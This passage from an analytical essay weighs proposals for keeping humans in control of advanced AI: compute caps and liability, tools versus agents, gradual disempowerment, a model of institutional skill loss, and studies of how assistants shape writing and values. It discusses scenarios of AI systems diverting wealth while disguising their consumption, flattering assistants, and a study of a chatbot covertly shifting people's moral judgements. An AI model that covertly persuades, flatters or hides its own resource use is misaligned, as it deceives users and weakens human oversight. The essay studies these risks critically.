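The limits would become less effective as AI developers learned to get the same performance from less computing. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computing needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If leading models improved at that rate, the computing they needed would fall nearly a hundredfold in five years. To keep blocking the same abilities, the agency would have to lower the limit from 10^27 to about 10^25 FLOP, the level at which reporting begins today. Cheaper hardware would also bring many more organisations under the rules. Aguirre admits this and says that the limits would mainly provide more time.

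### Liability

Until regulators are ready, Aguirre would rely on lawsuits. A company that builds a system strong in all three properties would face strict liability and would have to pay for any harm the system caused, even if nobody could prove the company was careless. Everyone involved in making the system would share that liability. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence and face criminal charges in the worst cases. A judge could also halt a dangerous project before it did any harm.

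Developers could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, or that it used less than a tenth of the permitted computing. A company's lawyers and insurers would then have a reason to prefer tools. This should work when someone is left to bring a lawsuit and someone can pay the damages. Damages would not help after a catastrophe, and Aguirre agrees that governments need to regulate risks on that scale in advance.

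The three properties in the test are hard to separate, a problem that neither lawsuits nor licences solve. Aguirre notes that greatly improving a system in one of them tends to improve it in the others, and that a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. Bayesian Investor quotes a remark that "the smart part is not the agent-y part" and takes it as support for Drexler, since developers can then have the intelligence without the agency. But the remark also implies that agency is easy to add once somebody has built the intelligence. Aguirre therefore counts a system as autonomous if someone could easily make it so. On that definition, a highly capable chatbot that anyone can connect to a simple program and leave running is already a general agent. A policy against agents then becomes a policy against very capable general models, or at least against releasing them for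 others to modify.

### Why critics expected agents

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued against Drexler in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), on the blog Thinking Complete. He thinks that more powerful services are harder to make safe, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent.

Ngo bases his doubt about combining weak services on how people think. To write his essay, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, draw on years of background knowledge, and revise the impression as he wrote. He does not see how anyone could divide that work between one service that understands and another that writes. A trained network might find a good division, but people might not be able to follow it, and Drexler's plan requires each part to do a job that people understand. Shah points out that in vision and language, systems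 that learned a whole task from start to finish overtook systems that engineers had assembled from parts. He expected services to arrive before general agents, and general agents to outperform them later at most tasks.

The services also need a coordinator. Ngo suspects that a system able to assign other systems to any large project would need broad knowledge, planning skill and a long time to work, and so would look much like the agent Drexler hoped to avoid. Ngo guesses that Drexler would want to build the coordinator from bounded services too, which would again raise the question of whether systems divided in this way can compete.

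Ngo's other objection, which does not depend on technology, is that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can no longer improve on one AI's advice or on how another AI carries it out. The company might then tell the combined system to maximise shareholder value, a goal with no natural end. Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. The scenario is in tension with his expectation that leaders will keep strategic decisions for themselves. Existing executives can refuse to give up their posts, but a rival firm that never had a human chief executive would not need anyone to agree to step down.

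### What the agents of 2026 show

Drexler's forecast has been right in some respects. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits him with seeing, before ChatGPT existed, that people would first encounter powerful AI as a collection of interacting services rather than one inscrutable agent. Companies sell AI by the task, and AI does a growing share of AI research without any single machine rewriting itself.

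Drexler wrongly expected a different system for each service. One general model can now translate, write programs and answer medical questions, and developers adapt it to a job with a little extra training or a page of instructions. He also underestimated the demand for agents. The leading companies sell general models that plan and act for hours, and OpenAI's own staff give them research tasks. Drexler has since accepted that language models make general agents easier to build than he had thought, and that dangerous ones could emerge fairly easily, perhaps unavoidably. Even in 2019 he wrote that there was "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that somebody would probably build unsafe agents unless others actively prevented it.

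Ngo and Shah therefore predicted more accurately what developers would build. The evidence is weaker on whether these agents will come to pursue unlimited goals. An agent that spends a day repairing a program and then stops is still performing a bounded task, which Drexler's scheme allows. A lead agent that divides a job among subagents resembles both Drexler's coordinating service and the overseer that worried Ngo. The strongest evidence against Drexler would be a shift from finishing assignments to pursuing open-ended aims, such as running a company for profit year after year.

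The partial failure of Drexler's prediction about what developers would choose shows that they will not avoid general agents merely because tools are available. Aguirre already assumes this, which is why he proposes laws. The popularity of agents makes such laws harder to enforce, but it doesn't show that agents are safe, so it doesn't settle whether the policy would be wise.

80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* argues that if Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Code proved better at working alone, it would be because Anthropic had trained its models on such tasks, not because skill at reasoning had carried over to them. If so, companies chose to make models more autonomous and could have chosen otherwise, which strengthens the case for regulation. But a later developer might still cheaply add autonomy to a model that lacked it.

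Automated research poses a different difficulty, because Drexler's plan needs people who can direct it. He argues that basic research needs little human guidance, since a better training method harms nobody until someone applies it, and that people can supervise the applications. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 443*, reports that workshop participants expected human oversight of AI research to decline as AI did more of the work, and faster progress to make it harder to notice a problem, understand it and intervene. Both views allow for fewer people in the laboratory, but they differ on whether people outside it could keep up. Drexler's separation of research from application is weakest where a new method gives models abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

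### What obedient tools would preserve

If the policy succeeded completely, the world would have excellent tools and no general agents. Humans would still make the decisions, which is one sense in which their values could survive. The policy would also do much to reduce value fragility, because nobody would have to specify a whole morality correctly at the first attempt. A tool built on a slightly wrong specification of what its user wants would make a mistake in one job, and the user could correct it.

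But tools carry out what people want, whether it is good or bad. Fisher notes in *Liberty by Design* that most soldiers would refuse to fire on civilians even under orders, which limits what a commander can do with them. A fully automated army would remove that limit. The ruling family that conditioned everyone to care about its monuments needed only obedient machines, and each machine could have passed Aguirre's test as a narrow tool for policing, teaching or surveillance.

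Developers could build refusals into tools, and Aguirre describes systems that mostly obey but will not break the law or harm others. Someone would then have to decide what the tools refuse to do, which is a smaller version of the problem of giving values to machines. A short list of prohibitions is easier to write than a complete account of what is good, but it would offer less protection against a government that writes both the laws and the prohibitions.

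The tools could also change what people want. Drexler warns of services that "please the people they harm". In *Engineering the future*, Aguirre expects companies to move from choosing addictive posts to generating content tailored to hold one person's attention. That person would still formally control the tool, as a gambler controls the app that made him crave the next spin. Aguirre proposes assistants with a legal duty to put their users first, as lawyers must with clients. This would help against manipulation by sellers, but less when users ask to be flattered.

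Wei Dai thought Drexler paid too little attention to such problems, giving them three short paragraphs in a report of over 200 pages. He argued that even without deliberate misuse, AI can cause harm by changing the conditions people live in faster than their judgement can adapt. Shah was more hopeful that services could help, for example by pointing out people's blind spots or warning how a new technology might disrupt society. Wei Dai doubted that narrow tools could do this. Because a new technology has few precedents to learn from, a useful warning might require the general reasoning that the policy was meant to avoid. It might also arrive only after simpler services had made the dangerous technologies available.

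Diversity is also uncertain under the policy. Millions of people could direct their tools to different ends, so no single set of goals would shape everything. But preventing general agents would concentrate power, because whoever controlled the chip licences could switch off other people's systems. Aguirre concedes that within one country his scheme looks much like nationalising computation. Releasing models freely would spread power more widely, but users could then remove the safeguards. As a compromise, he suggests public or non-profit developers and public shares in AI companies. Regulators could also require several independent bodies to agree before a licence was refused.

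The policy would also delay some benefits of AI. Aguirre believes that tools could provide almost everything people want from AI, since the world already has physicists and doctors who could use them, but he accepts that cures for some diseases would come later than they might with general agents. He argues that waiting is still better, because almost everyone could enjoy the benefits later, whereas a disaster would be permanent. This argument is persuasive for a delay of a few years but weakens as the delay lengthens, because more people would die before they could benefit. However, Aguirre would let humanity end the delay and build more powerful systems once it could control them and had agreed to build them, so today's choice would not bind all later generations.

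A ban on general agents would not stop people from handing their decisions over to specialised tools. In Bostrom's scenario, uploads gave up their abilities one at a time because each module they used did the job better, and people with excellent tools could give up their decisions in the same way. People might lose most of their influence even if every machine remained specialised.

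## Institutions that no longer need people

Jan Kulveit and five co-authors use the term *gradual disempowerment* for a piecemeal loss of human influence, without any seizure of power. Their 2025 paper of that name starts from the premise that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because these systems could not run without human participation. Firms needed workers, governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, and songs and religions needed people to pass them on. If machines can fill these roles more cheaply, the same institutions could continue while serving people less and less.

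According to the paper, people control institutions explicitly by voting, choosing what to buy and deciding what to teach their children. They also have implicit control because institutions need them. Even a ruler who cared nothing for farmers would have a reason to keep them fed, because they grow the grain and pay taxes. In the discussion under Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to the paper, one commenter notes that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens. The commenter thinks this protection lasts only while the economy needs people. Nobody knows how well votes and purchases would influence institutions that didn't need people, because every society so far has depended on human work.

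### Economies, states and cultures

In a market economy, people have explicit control through their spending, since firms stop making what nobody buys. But most people earn that money by working, so their power as customers depends on employers needing them. Employers also have to offer pay and conditions that people will accept, and a strike can stop production. If AI does the work more cheaply, people lose their bargaining power and much of their spending power. A household without wages may have to bid for electricity against a data centre that can pay far more. The economy could still grow quickly, because firms can sell to one another and to whoever owns the machines.

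Citizens control a state through elections and courts. They also influence it because it needs their taxes, labour and at least grudging consent. Officials can stall, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that collects most of its revenue from AI companies, and uses machines for administration and policing, has less reason to worry about losing its citizens' cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. The politicians would still sign the laws but might understand little of them. Drago and Laine similarly argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful people everywhere would have an incentive to break the modern social contract once capital and control over AI mattered far more than workers.

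People shape culture explicitly by choosing what to read, watch and believe. They also limit it implicitly, because ideas have needed living people to spread them. A creed that forbade its followers to eat would die out with them. AI systems can write, perform and recommend, and can also make up much of the audience, so a creed that harmed people might keep spreading after those people were gone. Davidson calls this a great point, but expects people to retain control through demand, because they will own most of the wealth and will prefer culture that is good for them. Kulveit replies that culture largely determines what people prefer. He says that people on very low incomes who run anonymous political accounts already influence what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk has more than ten million times their wealth.

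### How losses spread

Suppose freight companies replace most of their drivers and clerks. The drivers lose their wages, and their union can no longer stop deliveries. The government loses the drivers' income tax and relies more on tax from the companies, which can threaten to move abroad. The companies spend some of their savings on lobbying for further automation and on media that portray human drivers as slow and dangerous. Many voters come to agree, and they may be right. If somebody later proposes a law to protect people's influence, the people it would help will have less money, less standing and fewer allies than before.

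Davidson asks why the three systems would not keep each other good, given that they start out reasonably good. A healthy democracy can regulate companies, for example, and well-paid people can fund independent newspapers. One of the paper's co-authors replies that the economy and culture could just as easily go wrong together. Neither argument shows which direction is more likely. But cheaper machine labour affects all three systems at once, so there may be no healthy system left to rescue the others. This is the main reason to expect a downward spiral, though it is weaker if some countries or industries automate much later than others.

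### No hostile machine, and no general one

The companies in the freight example could use one system for driving, another for scheduling and a third for accounts. None of these systems seeks power, and none would need to understand the others' work. How much the companies still need people depends on how many human roles the systems fill together. A ban on general agents would therefore slow the loss of those roles only where it kept people in jobs that specialised tools could not do.

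Aligning each system with its user may not help much either. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* predicts that people would keep giving AI more power even after developers had solved alignment to a given user and developer. A bank's loan system may do exactly what the bank wants without representing the borrower, and a ministry's system may do exactly what the ministry wants without representing the citizen. Competition puts pressure on these institutions, much as it did on Bostrom's outsourcing uploads.

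Kulveit distinguishes between serving an institution and serving the people nominally in charge of it. In his reply to Davidson, he argues that an AI aligned with the US government as an institution would leave officials to rubber-stamp its decisions, and that an AI aligned personally with the president would turn a republic into a dictatorship. Davidson asks why officials would not see this coming and change the AI's goals, or why an AI that served the state would not pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people.

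Much of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. In his argument, Kulveit assumes AI that does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between those wants in a way that is not egregiously bad. He agrees that the problem would disappear if AI carried out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, but that is a far higher standard. Another co-author thinks a solution to alignment might exist and go unused, because aligned systems would perform worse and companies that adopted them would lose business.

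### People who own capital

The most common objection is that people would still own the machines. Davidson accepts that human wages would disappear but points out that if AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, competition among easily copied workers might push those wages down to the cost of the computers they run on, leaving the AI systems nothing to save. He therefore expects wealth and power to become highly concentrated among a few people. He guesses that a future in which alignment is solved but everyone still loses power is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

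Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues from the history of the landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowners held most of the capital and controlled politics, and the new factories and railways needed enormous investment. Yet within one or two centuries, landowners had become minor players. The best returns came from new kinds of capital that they didn't understand, and founders often built large firms with small loans and little outside investment. Millidge expects the same in an AI economy. Nobody can buy a share of everything, because the fastest growth tends to happen in new firms that outsiders cannot easily invest in.

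Millidge also argues that owners cannot keep their share of a growing economy unless they capture all the new value. If even 1% of it goes to newcomers in each round of growth, the owners' share shrinks towards zero. That is true, but how fast it shrinks depends heavily on how much the newcomers get. Suppose people own everything at first, and machines keep a fixed part of the new wealth that people's property produces. After the economy has doubled ten times, to 1,024 times its original size, the results are as follows.

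| Part of the new wealth that machines keep | People's share of all wealth | People's wealth, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 974 |
| 10% | 60% | 613 |
| 50% | 6% | 58 |

With a 1% leak, people would control nearly everything for a very long time. Millidge believes the share of value that now goes to established owners is probably below half, which would match the last row. But the newcomers who overtook the aristocracy were other people, and humanity as a whole would lose its share only if the machines ended up with the wealth.

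Davidson doubts that competition would cause this, since an owner can let an AI make as much money as possible and still keep the proceeds. To make the best case for the other side, he suggests that machines might take wealth without legally owning it. People might have to use systems that do a little for them but divert more than 99% of the gains to the systems' own purposes. One commenter adds that such systems could disguise their own consumption as a business expense, which would also make it hard to tax. Both suggestions require AI that is at least partly misaligned.

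Ownership may also bring little control. Millidge observes that shareholders already know far less about a company than its managers do, and that the gap would grow if the managers were AI systems that thought faster and worked in industries no human investor understood. Kulveit compares such owners to the British monarch. Officials still collect customs in the monarch's name, but the monarch has almost no say in how much they collect or how the government spends it. A reader objected that British kings did not lose power gradually and without noticing. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way with those examples in mind. The comparison shows that formal ownership can survive without power, but not that people would give up the power without noticing.

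People could lose control without becoming poor. Millidge thinks almost everyone could live in abundance for decades or centuries while humanity's share of the economy approached zero. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* considers it unlikely that people would survive for long after AI took control of the future. The difference depends largely on whether it would be easier for machines to expand elsewhere or to take the land and energy people use.

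### Loyal advisers

People about to lose their influence could ask an AI for help. In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that the problem would be mostly resolved if everyone had a capable AI representative aligned with their interests. It would invest their money as skilfully as anyone else's, and warn them when shareholders were losing control of a company or voters were losing control of a democracy. To make such representatives available, he would require AI companies to let other firms retrain their models, so that many suppliers could compete to offer the most loyal representative.

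Kulveit's *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) replies that states and corporations would have representatives too, and could afford better ones. Someone who sues a large company today faces more expensive lawyers, but a clever opponent can sometimes outwit them because they are still human. A cheap AI model would have a much poorer chance against the most powerful model available, running for as long as its owner liked. A company's systems could also share information and follow one plan, which would be harder for the representatives of a million people with different instructions. Kulveit still thinks representatives would help, but says people also need something like a state that aims to empower its citizens.

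He may be too pessimistic about coordination, because representatives could negotiate with each other far faster than people do. A harder problem is whether they would have anything to bargain with. One critic of Greenblatt imagines a manual labourer whom robots outperform at everything, and asks what a representative could do for someone with nothing to offer. Good advice preserves the influence people already have, so they would need it before they lost that influence. Even then, the critic expects governments to insist that representatives put obeying the law first, and then to rewrite the law.

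The advice might be most useful to the few people who run leading states and AI companies. Davidson finds it hard to see how they could lose power if truthful AI warned them, since they are few enough to agree and have every reason to. One of the paper's co-authors answers that some would knowingly choose to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and let their AI do as it pleased afterwards. Rivals who cared about the longer term would then have to match them or fall behind. Leaders also already regularly appoint bad advisers even when better ones are available. Trying to defend the paper, Davidson imagines companies that stop selling truthful AI because customers prefer flattery, and then come to believe their own products. He finds this coherent but not very likely, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and that honesty might carry over to other questions.

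### Taxes and resistance

States could redistribute the wealth. Davidson suggests taxing the income of AI systems at more than 50%, or giving every citizen an investment fund from which they could legally spend only the returns. Once set up, the funds would provide an income that did not depend on a new decision each year. Kulveit replies that these schemes, and property rights themselves, work only while a state enforces them. Wages give people some protection against a bad government, because workers who lose their savings can earn more. A population without work would be like pensioners, who may have nothing else if they lose their pensions.

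People would still be able to vote, however, and states usually compel companies to pay tax. Redistribution seems workable as long as elections decide who controls the police and the army. It is in danger if a government can ignore an election because it no longer needs people's cooperation. Setting up a redistribution fund while people can still strike is therefore safer than promising to set one up later.

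Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues includes feedback that makes each loss worse but none that slows it down, so society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Rumours of a bank's failure, for example, can cause a run on a sound bank. Fear of AI could therefore lead to strikes, new parties and laws long before machines had replaced most workers. Jedlička adds that the most serious disruptions may come from such reactions as well as from advanced AI itself.

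Davidson's objection is strong against any claim that disempowerment is inevitable, but weaker if people resist too late, because a strike works only while the employer still needs the strikers. He thinks the slow pace would allow people to understand the problem as it developed and respond better than they could today. But they would also be losing the power to act during those years.

### A model of policy myopia

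People might also lose the skill to respond. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models this possibility mathematically. Policy myopia is governments' tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect larger, less visible risks. In the model, AI systems draw attention to whatever provokes the strongest reaction. Human deliberation then looks too slow, so institutions delegate more decisions to AI, and their staff get less practice at making them. Meanwhile, the values built into the AI systems stay fixed, and eventually nobody has the expertise to revise them.

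Let *C* be an institution's capacity to question and change what AI recommends, and *D* the share of decisions it delegates. Sahoo's main equation is

next year's *C* = this year's *C* × (1 − δ*D* − α),

where δ is the loss caused by delegation, and α applies only in years when the institution leaves its capacity unused. As *C* falls, *D* rises. With Sahoo's main estimates of 8% for δ and 9% for α, an institution that delegates everything and never practises loses 17% of its remaining capacity each year, and half of it in under four years. Below some threshold, rebuilding would cost more than any institution was willing to spend. The time taken to reach that threshold depends heavily on the two rates.

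| Scenario | δ | α | Years until recovery is no longer feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3% | 2% | 40–50 |
| Main estimate | 8% | 9% | 15–20 |
| Fast | 15% | 15% | 8–12 |

Formal rights to challenge AI decisions, combined with rules that give neglected problems more weight, extend the main estimate from about 18 years to 25. Separate, protected budgets for prevention extend it to 38. Sahoo finds that capacity recovers only with a full package of reforms, which also reserves some decisions for people, sets up forums to debate values and limits the use of economic power to buy political influence.

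Sahoo regards the threshold as robust because it appears in all three scenarios. But the equation has no term for hiring, training or practice, so capacity can never rise. Any constant amount of delegation eventually reduces it to zero, and the rates determine only how soon. The equation alone could not produce the recovery that Sahoo reports under the full reforms. If training restored 5% of the missing capacity each year, then even with full delegation and no practice, capacity would level off at about 23% of its original level under the main estimates and at 50% in the slow scenario. Whether that was enough would depend on the threshold, but the decline would no longer be inevitable.

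The evidence for the rates is also weak. Sahoo takes them partly from studies of outsourcing and prison privatisation, which are at least related. But one article cited for skill loss is about short-term memory for words, and its title says this memory does not decay with time. Sahoo also reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, adjusted for inflation, and describes this as a fall from 86% to 52% of all federal spending. Those percentages imply a total budget of about $175 billion, but the real budget is in the trillions. Most of the fall also happened before governments made much use of AI.

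The dates therefore deserve little confidence. The mechanism is more plausible, since officials who never make decisions themselves will find it hard to tell when a machine has made a bad one. They would then still have the formal right to overrule AI but no longer know enough to use it.

### What pay figures can show

If employers are starting to need people less, workers' share of income should fall. In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits for US employees were 49.6% of gross domestic income, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). This puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

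Most of the decline in workers' share of income is older than today's AI. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) reports that the share fell from 58% in 1980 to 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025, while corporate profits rose from 7.2% of income to 11.7%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates the share differently, but its measure also fell, from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. Fortune (2026) quotes the economist Gregory Daco as saying that the productivity gains behind the gap between output and pay largely predate the AI boom.

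Economists have several other explanations for the decline in labour's share of income. GDN Online mentions weaker trade unions and globalisation. Prices have also risen faster than wages recently. Some of the decline is due to accounting. *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* describes research by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, who attribute about a third of it to business owners, often doctors or consultants, who report earnings from their own work as profit for tax reasons. In Liberty Street Economics' *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York compared the fall since the COVID pandemic with earlier ones. S&P Global (2026) reports that they found the same forces at work within industries as before, and that one of them said the share seemed to be falling in all industries. If AI were the main cause, the fall would probably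 be concentrated in the industries that use it most.

Workers' share of gross domestic income fell by 1.8 percentage points between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, compared with an average fall of about 0.15 points a year from 1980 to 2025. AI may have contributed, but so may inflation, and a change over a single year can be misleading.

Even a fall in the labour share that AI had clearly caused would not by itself show gradual disempowerment. The income workers lose would still go mostly to people who own shares and businesses, as Davidson predicts. The labour share also measures how much employers pay people, while the paper's argument is about whether employers could manage without them. A hospital might spend only a third of its budget on staff and still have to close if they walked out. Sahoo suggests more direct indicators for governments, including how often people challenge an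 AI system's recommendations and how long experts in prevention stay in their jobs. Another would be whether an agency could still do its work for a month with its AI systems switched off.

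## A few AI models advising billions of people

People could keep their jobs, votes and property and still lose their values if the advice they relied on changed what they wanted or stopped it from changing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White et al., 2026) reports that over a billion people use language models every week. A handful of companies supply most of them. Priests, teachers and newspapers also shape what people care about, but each reaches only a small part of humanity.

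### Lock-in, drift and collapse

Advice that stopped people's values from changing could cause value lock-in. Value drift is a change in values that nobody chose. Value collapse replaces rich values with thin ones that are easy to measure. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates collapse with a person who joins a social network for meaningful connection. The network records this wish as engagement, its managers count daily active users, and its investors look at quarterly revenue, though nobody decided that friendship was unimportant.

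An assistant could make the same substitution. Someone who wants the energy to play with their children might ask for help with healthy living, and the assistant might work on their blood pressure and step count instead. If the person comes to care mainly about those numbers, their original value has collapsed.

Protecting people from one of these failures can expose them to another. Fixed principles, for example, prevent drift but may cause lock-in. The failures can also occur together. A school system that built test scores into every child's AI tutor would lock in a value that had already collapsed.

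### How an assistant can hold its user back

Tomašev and colleagues, three researchers at Google DeepMind, built a mathematical model of how people and personal AI assistants shape each other's values. Their simulations usually contain 1,000 people, each with an assistant, and represent values as positions on 60 scales. On any one scale, let *V* be a person's position, *M* the assistant's estimate of it, and *E* the position that would serve the person best in current conditions. *E* moves as technology and society change.

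At each step, the assistant corrects part of the error in its estimate:

next *M* = *M* + λ(*V* − *M*)

The person's values move as well:

next *V* = *V* + α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*) + *s*(*N* − *V*) + a small random change

*N* is the average position of the person's friends. The person learns from experience at rate *w*, conforms to friends at rate *s* and follows the assistant at rate α. Because the assistant built its estimate from past behaviour, its advice pulls the person back towards their earlier values. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", although it measures how strongly the assistant influences its user.

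If *E* moves steadily in one direction, and we ignore friends and chance, the person stays a constant (1/*w*)(1 + α/λ) steps behind. The table uses the model's default *w* of 0.05. Its last column shows how long a person takes to make up half of a single sudden change in *E*.

| Assistant's influence (α) | Assistant's learning rate (λ) | Steps behind a steadily changing world | Steps to make up half of a sudden change |
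|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | 14 |
| 0.1 (default) | 0.1 (default) | 40 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 27 |

At the default settings, the assistant doubles the person's lag. A more influential assistant makes the lag much longer, but one that learns faster removes most of the extra lag.

People in the model have little reason to notice that they are behind the world. They decide how often to use the assistant by how well it matches their current values, and that match depends on the assistant's learning rate but not on its influence. If *E* moves at the default speed of 0.002 a step, people use the assistant 99.8% of the time whether they are 40 steps behind or 120. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. A flattering assistant makes the trap worse by hiding even the small mismatch that remains.

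If half of what people learn about the world also comes through the assistant, the default lag rises from 40 steps to 90. Institutions can slow down too. If they adjust to public opinion as fast as people adjust to them, society changes at half the pace that outside conditions would otherwise set. With default assistants, the pace falls to a third, and with the most influential slow learners in the table, it falls to a seventh.

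The researchers also tried an assistant that reduces its influence when its user is far from *E*. This worked well only if the assistant also learned faster during that time. Otherwise it kept an outdated estimate of the user's values and pulled the user back toward that estimate once its influence recovered. A real assistant would need some substitute for *E*, since nobody can measure *E* itself.

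### What the model assumes

The model assumes that values should move towards *E*, so any delay counts as a loss. This assumption, more than the mathematics, produces the result that more influence is always worse. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that conditions may instead push people towards something terrible, such as weaker protection for human rights. In that case, an assistant that kept reminding people of their earlier values would help them.

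Lock-in in this model is also milder than the word suggests. The effects of any single shock provably die away, so a person with a slow assistant eventually catches up. But the model has no births or deaths, so it cannot show what happens to children who have never lived without an assistant.

Nobody has measured α for real people or knows whether a step represents a day or a year, and the estimated harm depends heavily on such numbers. On the model's scale of well-being, where a perfect fit with the world scores 1, a person without an assistant scores 0.997 under steady change and one with a default assistant scores 0.98. With the strong, slow assistant, the score falls to 0.87.

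### One set of principles for many cultures

Real assistants learn about their users, but they also follow principles written by their developers. Tomašev and colleagues add these principles to the model as a fixed position that constantly pulls on every assistant's estimate. A purely personal assistant stops pulling on its user once the world stops changing and its estimate becomes accurate. The pull of fixed principles is permanent because they don't adjust to users.

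Two communities might have circumstances that suit opposite values, +1 for one and −1 for the other. If the developer's principles sit at 0 and influence people as strongly as their own experience does, the communities end up at +0.5 and −0.5, which halves the difference between them. If the principles instead sit at +1, only the second community moves, from −1 to 0. This uneven case may be more realistic, since earlier research cited by Tomašev and colleagues found that models' default answers were closest to public opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries.

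Human conformity can have the same effect. Without AI, two such communities that influenced each other at the model's default rate would end up at about +0.33 and −0.33. AI can have this effect even on people who have never met, because their assistants' estimates can converge if the assistants learn from one another's output.

### Are people becoming more alike?

Language models tend to give similar answers to the same open-ended request. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers to each of 100 such requests from each of more than 70 models. It scored the similarity of the answers with a program that represents meaning as numbers. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request averaged above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, so switching to another company's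 model may not bring much variety.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. When they compared answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed that mark two to three times as often, so some repetition remains unexplained. Some repetition is also visible without a scoring program. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. But neither team asked people for metaphors, and people might choose rivers too. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied.

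There is better evidence that people's work becomes more alike when they use these models. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) combined six experiments with 1,017 participants and found that people working with AI produced less varied ideas than people working alone. The effect was large (−0.86 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −1.33 to −0.40).

AI's effect on what people write depends a lot on how they use it. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a chatbot. Those who had it write much of the text produced very similar essays, and took a neutral position 68.9% more often than people without AI. Those who used it lightly wrote essays as varied as those written without AI. The participants chose how much to use it, so the heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

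Another test avoids that problem. The researchers took 86 student essays from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and asked three models to revise them using comments from human experts. The students' own revisions had changed the essays slightly, in many directions. The models changed them much more, all in the same direction, and often altered the conclusion even when asked only to correct the grammar.

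Such changes can also affect the standards institutions use to judge work. Abdulhai and colleagues compared human and AI reviews of the same papers at a leading machine-learning conference, where a detection program had classed 21% of all reviews as AI-written. Although no committee had voted to change the priorities, the AI reviews gave less weight to a paper's clarity and significance and more to whether others could reproduce or scale up the work. They also scored papers one point higher on average.

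AI can also make some features of writing more varied. Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, had a model rewrite 1,375 student essays under three instructions. Variation in the essays' cohesion fell by 70% to 78%, but variation in the number of perspectives they considered increased. Depth of argument became more uniform under some instructions, but more varied when the model was specifically asked to strengthen the argument and add counterarguments.

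### From writing to values

None of these results shows that values are converging, because a person can submit a bland essay and still hold strong opinions. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured values directly in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. They asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend a decision, while others read a fixed list of AI-written considerations. Everyone then completed a standard values questionnaire.

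The conversations moved people towards personal concerns, mainly achievement and power, and away from social ones. The effect was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the model, and had disappeared by the next task, which people did without AI. Rahman and colleagues found no sign that participants' values or advice had become more alike. It is reassuring that the effect faded, but less so for someone who consults a chatbot before every hard decision, because they would make each decision before it faded.

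People's opinions can all move in one direction without becoming more alike. If three people score 2, 5 and 8 on a question and each gains a point, the average rises but the spread stays the same. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) found something close to this when 4,088 Americans discussed policy proposals with one of six models. About 44% said the conversation had changed their views. All six models changed opinions in similar ways, but the spread of opinion rose by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10, which was not significantly different from the change in a control group that discussed travel.

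Those changes were also similar in direction to the ones seen when citizens had met to hear experts and debate the same proposals. This is some of the best evidence that AI advice can change minds in ways people would endorse, although models might produce similar changes in a different way. Unlike the AI conversations, the citizens' debates also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans.

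A model instructed to persuade is more worrying. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot whose hidden task was to change their judgements. It made their judgements stricter or more lenient, with effects of 0.74 to 1.58 standard deviations, and the effects were larger two weeks later. Participants did not notice the intent, and found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one that had not changed their judgements. Ordinary assistants may have only small and temporary effects on values, but whoever writes their instructions could make those effects larger.

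### Holding firm or following

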